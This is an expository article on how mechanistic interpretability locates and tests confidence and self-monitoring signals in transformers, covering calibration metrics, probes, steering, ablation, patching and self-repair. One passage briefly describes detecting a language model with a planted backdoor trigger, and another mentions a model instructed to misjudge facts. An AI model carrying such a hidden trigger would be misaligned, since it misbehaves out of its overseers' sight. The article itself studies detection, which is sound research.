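# Locating, Measuring and Editing Metacognitive States in Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability

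## Metacognition and the parts of a transformer

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. For example, a student might notice that she has absorbed little of a page and reread it. Psychologists have long studied this ability by asking people how sure they are of an answer and then checking the answer. Since 2023, researchers have also applied the term to large language models, but the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) finds no agreement on what it means there. Some researchers use it for any prompt that tells a model to reflect and revise, while others reserve it for judgements that draw on the model's internal representations.

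Language models attach confidence percentages to their answers, decline questions and sometimes retract mistakes, as if they were assessing themselves. But they learned from human text in which people do all of this, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence of self-assessment. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, can provide further evidence. Researchers look for an internal signal that tracks whether an answer is right, measure how accurately it does so, then change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes too. They borrow their concepts from psychology, and nearly all their experiments are on one kind of network, the transformer.

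### Monitoring and control

The division of metacognition into monitoring and control comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a chapter on how people judge their own memories. It splits cognitive processes into two levels. Remembering, such as searching memory for the capital of Australia, happens at the object level, and the meta level holds a model of that process. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back, by which the meta level starts, continues or stops something at the object level.

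Neither monitoring nor control guarantees the other. Nelson and Narens allow for a mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it. This matters a good deal for neural networks, where a signal can be clearly present in the activations without affecting the output.

A person studying for an exam uses monitoring and control in a loop. She judges how well she has learned an item, compares that with the level she wants to reach, and either keeps studying it or moves to the next one. Her judgement can determine what she does even when it is wrong. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test. They then recalled 49% of the items. People can make such judgements before an answer, as with the feeling of knowing a name they can't recall, or after it, as with confidence in a name they have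 recalled. The different kinds of judgement made before an answer don't correlate highly with one another, which is a reason to doubt that people have a single confidence variable and not to assume that a network has one.

Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained. This is like studying how a telescope works and distorts, rather than taking its image at face value as early astronomers did. The same approach suits a model that prints "I am 80% sure". That sentence is an output with causes inside the network, and the percentage may or may not have much to do with how the network arrived at its answer.

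A metacognitive state is an internal variable that carries information about the system's own processing and that the system can use. A variable that registers only that a question concerns an obscure village fails the first condition. It may predict errors very well, because models often get questions about obscure villages wrong, but it carries information about the question rather than the processing. A variable that predicts errors but never influences anything fails the second condition. The definition does not involve consciousness.

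Some papers use a weaker criterion for metacognition. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) counts as monitoring any internal signal that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, even if no distinct part of the system does the evaluating. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) looks only at whether confidence predicts success, and leaves open whether models monitor themselves or mimic people who do. That is enough for deciding how far to trust an answer, but not for explaining where the confidence comes from.

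### Sensitivity and calibration

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in two main ways, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call explicit and implicit. The explicit way is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. The implicit way is to use the output probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer as it produces them. Steyvers and Peters report that the output probability usually separates right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence does.

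Confidence in any form can be judged by its sensitivity, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration, which is how closely its level matches the share of answers that are right. It can easily be good in one respect and poor in the other. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster whose forecasts average a 60% chance of rain. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 60% of the days.

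The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, one picks a confidence threshold, finds the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it, plots the first against the second, and repeats this for every threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

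AUROC = P(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ · P(C_right = C_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number n_b of answers in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

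Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven of them right, and attaches 70% confidence to every one. All ten fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Every pair is a tie, which counts as half, so AUROC is 10.5/21 = 0.5, the same as random confidence scores would get on average. The model's confidence scores therefore can't help a user identify the three wrong answers.

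If the answers stay the same but the confidence is 100% for each right one and 99% for each wrong one, an extreme case that Servajean and Servajean use, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs and AUROC is 1. But the model is almost certain of three wrong answers, so ECE rises to 0.297. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. If five of the right answers and one of the wrong ones have 90% confidence, and the other four answers have 60%, AUROC is 14.5/21, about 0.69, and ECE is 0.08.

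Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor sensitivity, because rescaling confidence values without changing their order can change ECE but leaves AUROC the same. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescale their models' output probabilities with a single number, fitted on 1,000 separate questions to minimise ECE. They treat AUROC as unaffected, which is only approximately true with four answer options, since their method can reorder some questions. Still, relabelling the scale cannot create a distinction between right and wrong answers that the confidence values lack. Calibration matters too, because a user who takes a poorly calibrated "99%" literally will be misled, however well the scale separates right answers from wrong ones.

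AUROC needs graded confidence. Sometimes the only output is a bare verdict, such as yes or no to the question "Is this answer right?", and then researchers turn to signal detection theory. Psychologists use it to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a mere habit of saying yes. Let H be the share of right answers that receive a yes and F the share of wrong answers that also receive one. The function z turns a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area below it. Then

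d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures the ability and c, the criterion, measures the habit; a negative c means a lean towards yes. A model that approves 84% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones has z-values of about 1 and −1, hence a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. A model that approves 98% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has z-values of about 2 and 0. Its d′ is again about 2, and its criterion is about −1. It lets half its errors through because it applies a laxer standard, although it separates right from wrong just as well.

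The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence behind the verdicts follows two normal curves of equal spread. Fleming and Lau warn that this assumption tends to fail when people judge their own answers. Cacioli tested it on output probabilities in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The normal curves fitted well, but the ratio of their spreads, which the formula assumes is 1, ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 on trivia questions, so a d′ for self-judgement is best read as a convenient summary.

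Sensitivity also depends on how good the system is at the task. Someone who guesses at random in a two-choice test is right half the time but can't tell which guesses were right. Meta-d′ corrects for this. It takes the confidence ratings that a person or model gave and estimates how well an ideal observer would have to perform the task to produce equally informative ratings. The ideal observer uses all the evidence behind each choice when rating confidence. Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the available evidence reached the confidence rating. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of that evidence was lost.

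Servajean and Servajean computed the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, including detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, with at least 10,000 trials for each estimate. AUROC rose and fell with d′ (rank correlation 0.9). In one comparison across models and tasks, Mistral had the better ratio but the worse AUROC because its task was harder for it. A difference in AUROC between two models can therefore come entirely from how much they know, rather than from how well they assess what they know.

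Meta-d′ needs a task with two options, though, and most questions people ask chatbots don't have that form. Cacioli used it for open-ended trivia in an earlier version of the same paper, then abandoned it because the ratio is near 1 by construction on such questions. Cacioli replaced it with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, which is the mutual information between confidence and correctness divided by the entropy of correctness. This share is zero for the ten answers at 70%, and it was between 0.15 and 0.30 for Cacioli's four models on trivia. All of these measures also depend on the answer key. Of the answers that human judges accepted, Cacioli's automatic grader had rejected 53% for one model and 26% for another. After the grading was corrected, the main finding, that less accurate models have more informative confidence, weakened on one set of questions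 and disappeared on the other.

### Two accounts of where confidence comes from

We can't tell from any of these numbers how a system arrives at its confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) sets out the main ways people might arrive at theirs, precisely enough to yield predictions. Suppose a person has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right. The direction d is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person receives evidence X_act, which is d plus normally distributed noise of variance σ², and answers "right" whenever X_act is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the answer matches d.

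On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same X_act that produced the answer. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, then

P(right | X_act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·X_act / σ²))

This exceeds one half exactly when X_act is positive, and so exactly when the person answers "right". With σ = 1 and a weak X_act of 0.05, confidence is 52.5%. Confidence can approach 50% but never fall below it, because the person would have given the other answer if the evidence had favoured it. Such a system can be unsure of its answer but cannot conclude that it has just made a mistake.

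In a second-order model, confidence draws on a second signal, X_conf, that is correlated with X_act but not identical to it. The evaluating process has no direct access to X_act, so it estimates how likely the answer is to be right from X_conf, the answer itself, and the general reliability of the two signals, much as a person would assess somebody else's answer. Confidence can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, and the system can commit to an answer and then judge it wrong. If the two signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one and can no longer detect errors.

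The two accounts thus differ on whether a system can detect its own errors. But Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate model, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If the person with X_act = 0.05 answers "right" and then receives a further sample of −1, the same formula, applied to the sum of −0.95, gives a confidence of 13% in that answer. This model allows for error detection without elaborate self-evaluation, and it is formally a special case of the second-order model. Evidence that a system recognises its own mistakes therefore rules out the pure first-order account but leaves open how elaborate the system's self-evaluation is.

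Comparing confidence before and after a choice gives a finer test of the models. In the full second-order model, the act of choosing is informative, so confidence given after a choice should separate right from wrong answers better than confidence given before it. Fleming and Daw found that pattern in a published experiment with anagrams. A better-known pattern, in which confidence tends to rise with the strength of the evidence on correct trials and fall with it on errors, can't distinguish the three models because all of them reproduce it. The second signal can also make meta-d′ larger than d′, since the evaluation may use information that the choice lacked.

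### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer takes a text and produces a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model used in much of the research on confidence, has about sixty layers.

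Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in a language model it looks backward only: the computation at a given token can use that token and the ones before it, never the ones after. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the list at each token separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to a running total, the residual stream:

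x ← x + attention(x and the lists at earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The list at one layer and one token is an activation. Activations are what researchers read out with probes and change by steering.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream at the current token into one score s_i for each entry i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into output probabilities:

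p_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The number τ is the temperature. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues fit it to recalibrate their models. The program that runs the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often average the logarithms of their probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has the same average as one with 0.6 for both tokens.

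The two accounts of confidence translate fairly directly into these parts. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, describe a first-order account, on which a model's stated confidence is a readout of its output probabilities. On a second-order account, it reflects a further computation that evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that a purely first-order model could not detect its errors under greedy decoding, because the token it chose was by definition the most probable one.

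That argument is slightly too strong for open-ended questions. If the best candidate has a probability of only 20%, the answer is probably wrong by the model's own estimate, and a simple threshold could flag it. But the output probabilities cannot rank another token above the one just chosen. So a more informative test is whether a model's judgement of its answer contains information that the output probabilities lack.

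Backward-only attention also determines where to look for such information. Activations at the first token after the answer, often just a line break, can draw on the whole question and answer, but not on a request to rate confidence that comes later in the prompt. The network therefore computes any evaluation of the answer at that token without a request. Steyvers and Peters suspected in 2025 that language models may not form second-order evaluations unless a prompt explicitly calls for them. Researchers can test this at the post-answer token, where Kumaran and colleagues report a confidence signal in both Gemma 3 27B and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

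## How an internal state is read, changed and tested

The activation at a post-answer token is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. Researchers have several methods for reading a confidence signal from these numbers, and several others for changing the numbers to test whether the model uses that signal.

### Reading an activation

The usual reading tool is a linear probe. Its input is a set of activations from one layer and one token position, each with a label, such as whether the model's answer was right. Training finds one weight for every number in the activation, plus a constant b, so that the weighted sum predicts the label:

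P(right | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is the probe's list of weights, and w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The probe outputs a probability for any new activation. Training the probe does not change the language model. Probes take little compute to train, so researchers train one for each layer and position and compare them to see where the information is easiest to read. Kumaran and colleagues did this with 3,000 trivia questions in their study of stated confidence, and tested each probe on questions left out of its training.

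Held-out questions matter because probes can fit even meaningless labels. An activation in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe of that size can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, barring coincidences in the data. As a further check, researchers shuffle the labels at random and retrain the probe many times, which shows how accurate the procedure looks when the labels carry no information. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) trained probes to detect whether an experimenter had altered a model's activations. The probes were right on 95.8% of held-out cases in one model and 75% in another, and none of 200 retrainings on shuffled labels did as well.

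Plain averaging also yields a direction. One averages the activations from runs in which the model was confident, does the same for unconfident runs, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | confident) − mean(h | unconfident)

Suppose activations had only three numbers. Two confident runs give (6, 0, 4) and (4, 2, 4), which average (5, 1, 4). Two unconfident runs give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), which average (1, 1, 1). The difference between the averages, v, is (4, 0, 3), and its length is √(16 + 9) = 5. The score of an activation h is its projection on v, (h · v) / 5. The confident runs score 7.2 and 5.6, and the unconfident ones 1.2 and 1.6. A new case, (2, 3, 1), scores (8 + 0 + 3) / 5 = 2.2. This is below 3.9, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores, so the case counts as unconfident. The second number does not affect the score because both groups average 1 there, but it could encode something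 else, such as the topic of the question.

A direction can score highly without being special. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a detector for a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The detector's direction came from contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it identified triggered runs with an AUROC above 0.99. One explanation is that triggered and ordinary runs are so far apart that many directions would separate them.

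Probes and mean differences need labels, so they find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is a small network that takes activations from large amounts of text and learns to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and each f is how much of that feature is present. Training penalises the use of many features at once. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, because models appear to represent more concepts than that by using overlapping directions. A person or another model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it. A transcoder works similarly, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features capture a step of the computation.

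Researchers have recently trained language models to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses a model that answers questions about activations, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The researcher puts placeholder tokens in the prompt and adds the activations under study at those positions. The model is trained on tasks with known answers, such as predicting which words came next in the source text.

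Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a paragraph of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the paragraph back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

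FVE = 1 − mean |h − ĥ|² / mean |h − h̄|²

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructors for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made many false claims about the source text, though their themes were more reliable than their details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Longer training is not a remedy either, since *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that it could lower performance on some tests of whether descriptions expose hidden knowledge or a misleading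 hint.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) presents evidence that models used to describe activations in words may draw on their own knowledge rather than on the activation. This is a particular problem when the description concerns confidence. If a description mentions doubt about the capital of an obscure district, the describing model could have recovered the question from the activation and added the doubt itself. Such descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses requires an intervention.

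### Changing an activation

Steering adds a direction to the activation during a run:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the toy example, steering the new case with α = 0.5 gives (4, 3, 2.5), which scores 4.7, on the confident side. With α = 1 it becomes (6, 3, 4) and scores 7.2, the same as the most confident run. The second number stays at 3. The later layers then compute from h′, and the researcher compares the output with that of an unaltered run.

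Kumaran and colleagues built their direction from the 25 trials with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 3% of the activation's length, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and applied it to different questions. A natural language autoencoder can also supply the direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation halfway through a couplet, changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". They then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

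If steering works, the direction can influence the behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction. Barez and colleagues point out that steering may affect several features or produce the same output by an unintended route.

Ablation removes information instead. The researcher replaces an activation with zeros or, more often, with an average over many runs, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. With a sparse autoencoder one can remove a single feature by subtracting its contribution, h′ = h − f·d. If the behaviour suffers, the ablated part was necessary for it, at least on those inputs. Barez and colleagues express this as a score, where M is performance on the behaviour:

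necessity = 1 − M(ablated) / M(intact)

If a model gets 80% right when intact and 60% after ablation, the ablated part has a necessity of 0.25. The important comparison is with the necessity of randomly chosen parts of the same size.

Averages are harder to interpret when the state is a matter of degree. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the average of confident and unconfident activations does not encode medium confidence, just as averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce "mediocre". In the toy example, however, the average of all four runs is (3, 1, 2.5), which scores exactly 3.9, halfway along the direction. If later layers read confidence from that direction, ablation would produce middling ratings. It is therefore safer to measure how often the rating changes, as Kumaran and colleagues do, than to interpret whether it rises or falls.

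Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with a saved activation substituted at one layer and token. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment can only find differences between the prompts, so patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language but reveal nothing about landmarks.

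To test whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, researchers first damage a run and then patch in one activation from the undamaged run. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer tokens with averages, so that the model could no longer assess its answer, and measured how much of its original rating came back:

recovery = (M_patched − M_damaged) / (M_clean − M_damaged)

If damage lowers a rating from 0.9 to 0.1 and patching raises it to 0.3, recovery is 25%. The restored activation is "sufficient" only in a limited sense, because it already contains the results of earlier layers that processed the undamaged answer, and later layers still have to turn it into a rating.

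A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple circuit. If component C responds only when A and B are both intact, ablating A alone disrupts C, but restoring A alone in a damaged run has no effect because B is still damaged. If C needs only one of A and B, ablating A has no effect, while restoring A is enough. A researcher who used only restoration in the first case, or only ablation in the second, would find C but miss both A and B.

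Patching copies everything in an activation, including parts unrelated to confidence. Replacing (2, 3, 1) with (6, 0, 4) from the confident run also changes the second number, which might itself change the behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for this by patching activations from trials with high and low stated confidence into other trials of both kinds, giving four combinations. Every swap brings in content from another trial, so only the additional effect of a donor with a different confidence level counts as evidence. They also matched donors and recipients on question and answer length.

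To block attention between two tokens, the researcher sets the attention weights from the later token to the earlier one to zero in every attention head across a range of layers. If the output changes, information was passing directly between those tokens at those layers. If nothing changes, the information may have passed at an earlier layer or travelled through other tokens. Kumaran and colleagues had this problem with a prompt that placed more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the rating, and had to write a shorter prompt to test the direct route.

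### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a state, but a metacognitive state must also be available for the system to use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect the model's answers. They used a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model they had instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's preference between "True" and "False" responded to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

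Ablation confirmed the difference. Over five repetitions, removing 23 features that appeared in both lists flipped an average of 10.5% of the model's answers, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The largest effect in the main experiment came from removing 54 shared features, which flipped 27% of answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. But nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", which means the features controlled the answer without making the model more honest.

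Information can also affect a network's output when a probe can hardly read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image networks that count objects, where intervening on the activations for the objects changed the count. In the final layers, a probe read the count accurately but interventions had no effect, apparently because attention had stopped passing the information to the token that produces the output.

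A probe's direction may also fail to steer the model, either because the model does not use the information or because the probe found the wrong direction for it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) distinguishes these cases using the birth years of famous people in Llama 2 7B. Earlier work had found a direction there that changes the model's answer, so if a probe's direction fails to steer, the probe found the wrong one. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights tended to favour directions that failed to steer.

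### Controls for interventions

Changing any activation can disturb a network, so researchers compare their change with an irrelevant one. A common control is a random direction of the same length. In the toy example, (0, 5, 0) is as long as v, and adding it to the new case gives (2, 8, 1). The score on v is still 2.2. When an activation has thousands of numbers, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to any given direction, so adding it tends to do little. Ferrara argues that beating such a control is therefore too easy, and that the random direction should disturb the model's output as much as the real one does. Matching the disturbance is harder than matching the length. Ferrara achieved it in one of eight models and overshot it in another.

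As a stricter control on location, Kumaran and colleagues repeated their interventions at the token directly after the post-answer token. Probes could read confidence there too, but patching at layer 25 recovered −1.4% of the model's confidence, compared with 24.3% at the post-answer token.

An altered activation might also be one that the network would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations for some class lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and a method that learns which directions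 to swap all shift activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it misleads researchers if it activates a normally dormant pathway that happens to produce the behaviour they expected.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether their interventions pushed activations outside the natural range by measuring the cosine between altered and original activations, which equals 1 when they point the same way. They report that all their interventions stayed within the range. Their figures support this for patching, ablation and steering at strength 2, but not for steering at strength 5. The cosine was 0.999 at strength 2 and between 0.992 and 0.994 at strength 5, while 90% of pairs of ordinary trials fell between 0.998 and 1. Steering moved activations at the neighbouring token about as far without affecting confidence, so the size of the shift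 alone does not explain the effect on confidence. The cosine is also a blunt measure here, because even unrelated trials usually score at least 0.998 with each other.

When the outcome is the model's own report that something has changed, the model may answer yes whether or not anything has. Researchers therefore include sham trials, in which they change nothing, and use d′ or AUROC to compare the rate of yes answers on real and sham trials. Sham trials matter most for concept injection, where the model has to notice an added concept.

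### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes networks in which removing one attention layer increases the effect of another, which makes up for part of the lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda put that part at about 70%.

The arithmetic in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how ablation can understate a component's contribution even when there is no backup part. If component P adds 2 to the score of the right word, and a later component N, which responds to P, subtracts 1.4, together they add 0.6. Ablating P also removes N's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6, although P was contributing 2.

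Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general has this form. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and varied the signal in the one or two most important neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway. The contribution of a later component to the verdict then followed a straight line:

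E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, working against the verdict, and +1 when ablation brings the signal to zero. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, although it appears to have compensated for the ablation. Of 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between. The law holds only within the natural range, and Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components because their output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsehood. Still, it gives researchers a practical alternative to a single ablation, whose dose depends on the data. They can vary the signal in steps and measure how the rest of the network responds.

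Copies of the same information in several places can also hide an effect. Kumaran and colleagues studied Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Ablating the post-answer token affected stated confidence no more than ablating the neighbouring token, yet patching the post-answer token into a damaged run restored much of the confidence. Probes showed that the information was also spread through the written reasoning, so the model could probably still use it after the ablation.

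## Signals of knowing that appear before the answer

A language model processes the whole question before it starts to answer, so the activation at the last token of the prompt can carry a prediction of how good the answer will be. Because the model has no answer to evaluate yet, the prediction has to rest on the question, on what the model retrieves while processing it, or on something as crude as whether a name in the question is familiar.

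### Training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer. They generated 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. A question with 20 correct answers entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so its target was effectively two thirds. They attached a small output unit that read the activation at the question's last token, and trained the whole network along with it.

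The target measures success rather than knowledge. AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that if the task were to name a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100, a model picking numbers at random would seem to know the answer about 75% of the time.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. With training only on trivia, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage and 0.624 on school maths word problems. Adding arithmetic, passage and programming questions to the training raised the AUROC on word problems to 0.752, although the training still included no word problems. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

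P(IK) also depended on the rest of the prompt, so it did not simply measure how obscure a question sounded. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. On maths problems, P(IK) was higher with correct hints than with hints that led to a wrong answer, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

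P(IK) could still have been an estimate of how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design and roughly equal ability but different training text. If P(IK) tracked only general difficulty, both models should give higher scores to the same questions. Instead, each gave higher scores to the questions that only it got right. Model A averaged 46.3% on questions only A got right and 40.8% on questions only B got right, while model B averaged 40.9% and 47.7% on the same two sets. The gap of about six points is evidence that P(IK) reflects some information specific to each model, but most of what it measured was common to both.

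A second comparison was less clear. Models that started from A and from B learned to predict A's successes equally well (AUROC 0.863), but the model that started from B was better at predicting B's successes (0.872 against 0.846). Because the training altered the whole network, even a perfect score would show only that a model can learn to predict its success, not that it had such a signal before this training.

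### Components shared by answers and predictions

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, studied eight open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters without modifying them. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the end of each question to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that were right. They then asked whether the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the prediction.

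Their main method was causal tracing, a form of patching into a damaged run. They replaced the input for a name, such as "Google Street View", with zeros, then restored one activation at a time from the undamaged run. At each location they measured m, the model's probability for the first token of the right answer, and p, the probe's prediction. If the same parts serve both, m and p should recover in the same proportion:

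(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_clean − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_clean − p_damaged)

Suppose erasing the name lowers m from 0.8 to 0 and p from 0.7 to 0.1. If restoring one activation brings p back to 0.4, recovering half of its loss, the formula predicts that m returns to 0.4. Across 100 simple factual questions, the formula explained more than 60% of the variance in m in most cases. For both measures, the important locations were the tokens of the name in earlier layers and the last token of the prompt in later layers.

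The match was looser when whole attention or MLP layers were ablated, with the change in the probe's output explaining a median of 33% of the variance in accuracy, although this beat chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Zeroing an early layer can also damage a model's ability to produce coherent text, which would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the question.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the prediction draws on the question-answering process itself. The result fits a first-order account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the probe reads only whether the name is familiar. Erasing a name removes both the facts attached to it and any sign that it is familiar, and restoring the name's activations brings both back, so such a probe would recover together with the answer. The two explanations make different predictions for confident mistakes about familiar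 names, but the tracing analysis excluded questions for which the model gave the right first token a probability of 5% or less.

One of the examples they kept does hint at a difference. When the question asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's prediction but lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google", below its level in the damaged run. They often found this pattern when the question already contained the answer.

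### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look directly for a familiarity signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They reproduced the main findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

They first sorted nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs by how well the model completed sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

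Next they recorded which features were active on the last token of each name, and scored every feature:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown films has a score of 0.7 for films. To find features that work for names in general, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature with 0.5 in every category would rank above one with 0.9 in three categories and 0.1 in the fourth. They repeated this with the sign reversed to find features for unknown names. The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model.

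The best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song. It was also more active on the titles of songs released after the model's training than on the titles of known songs.

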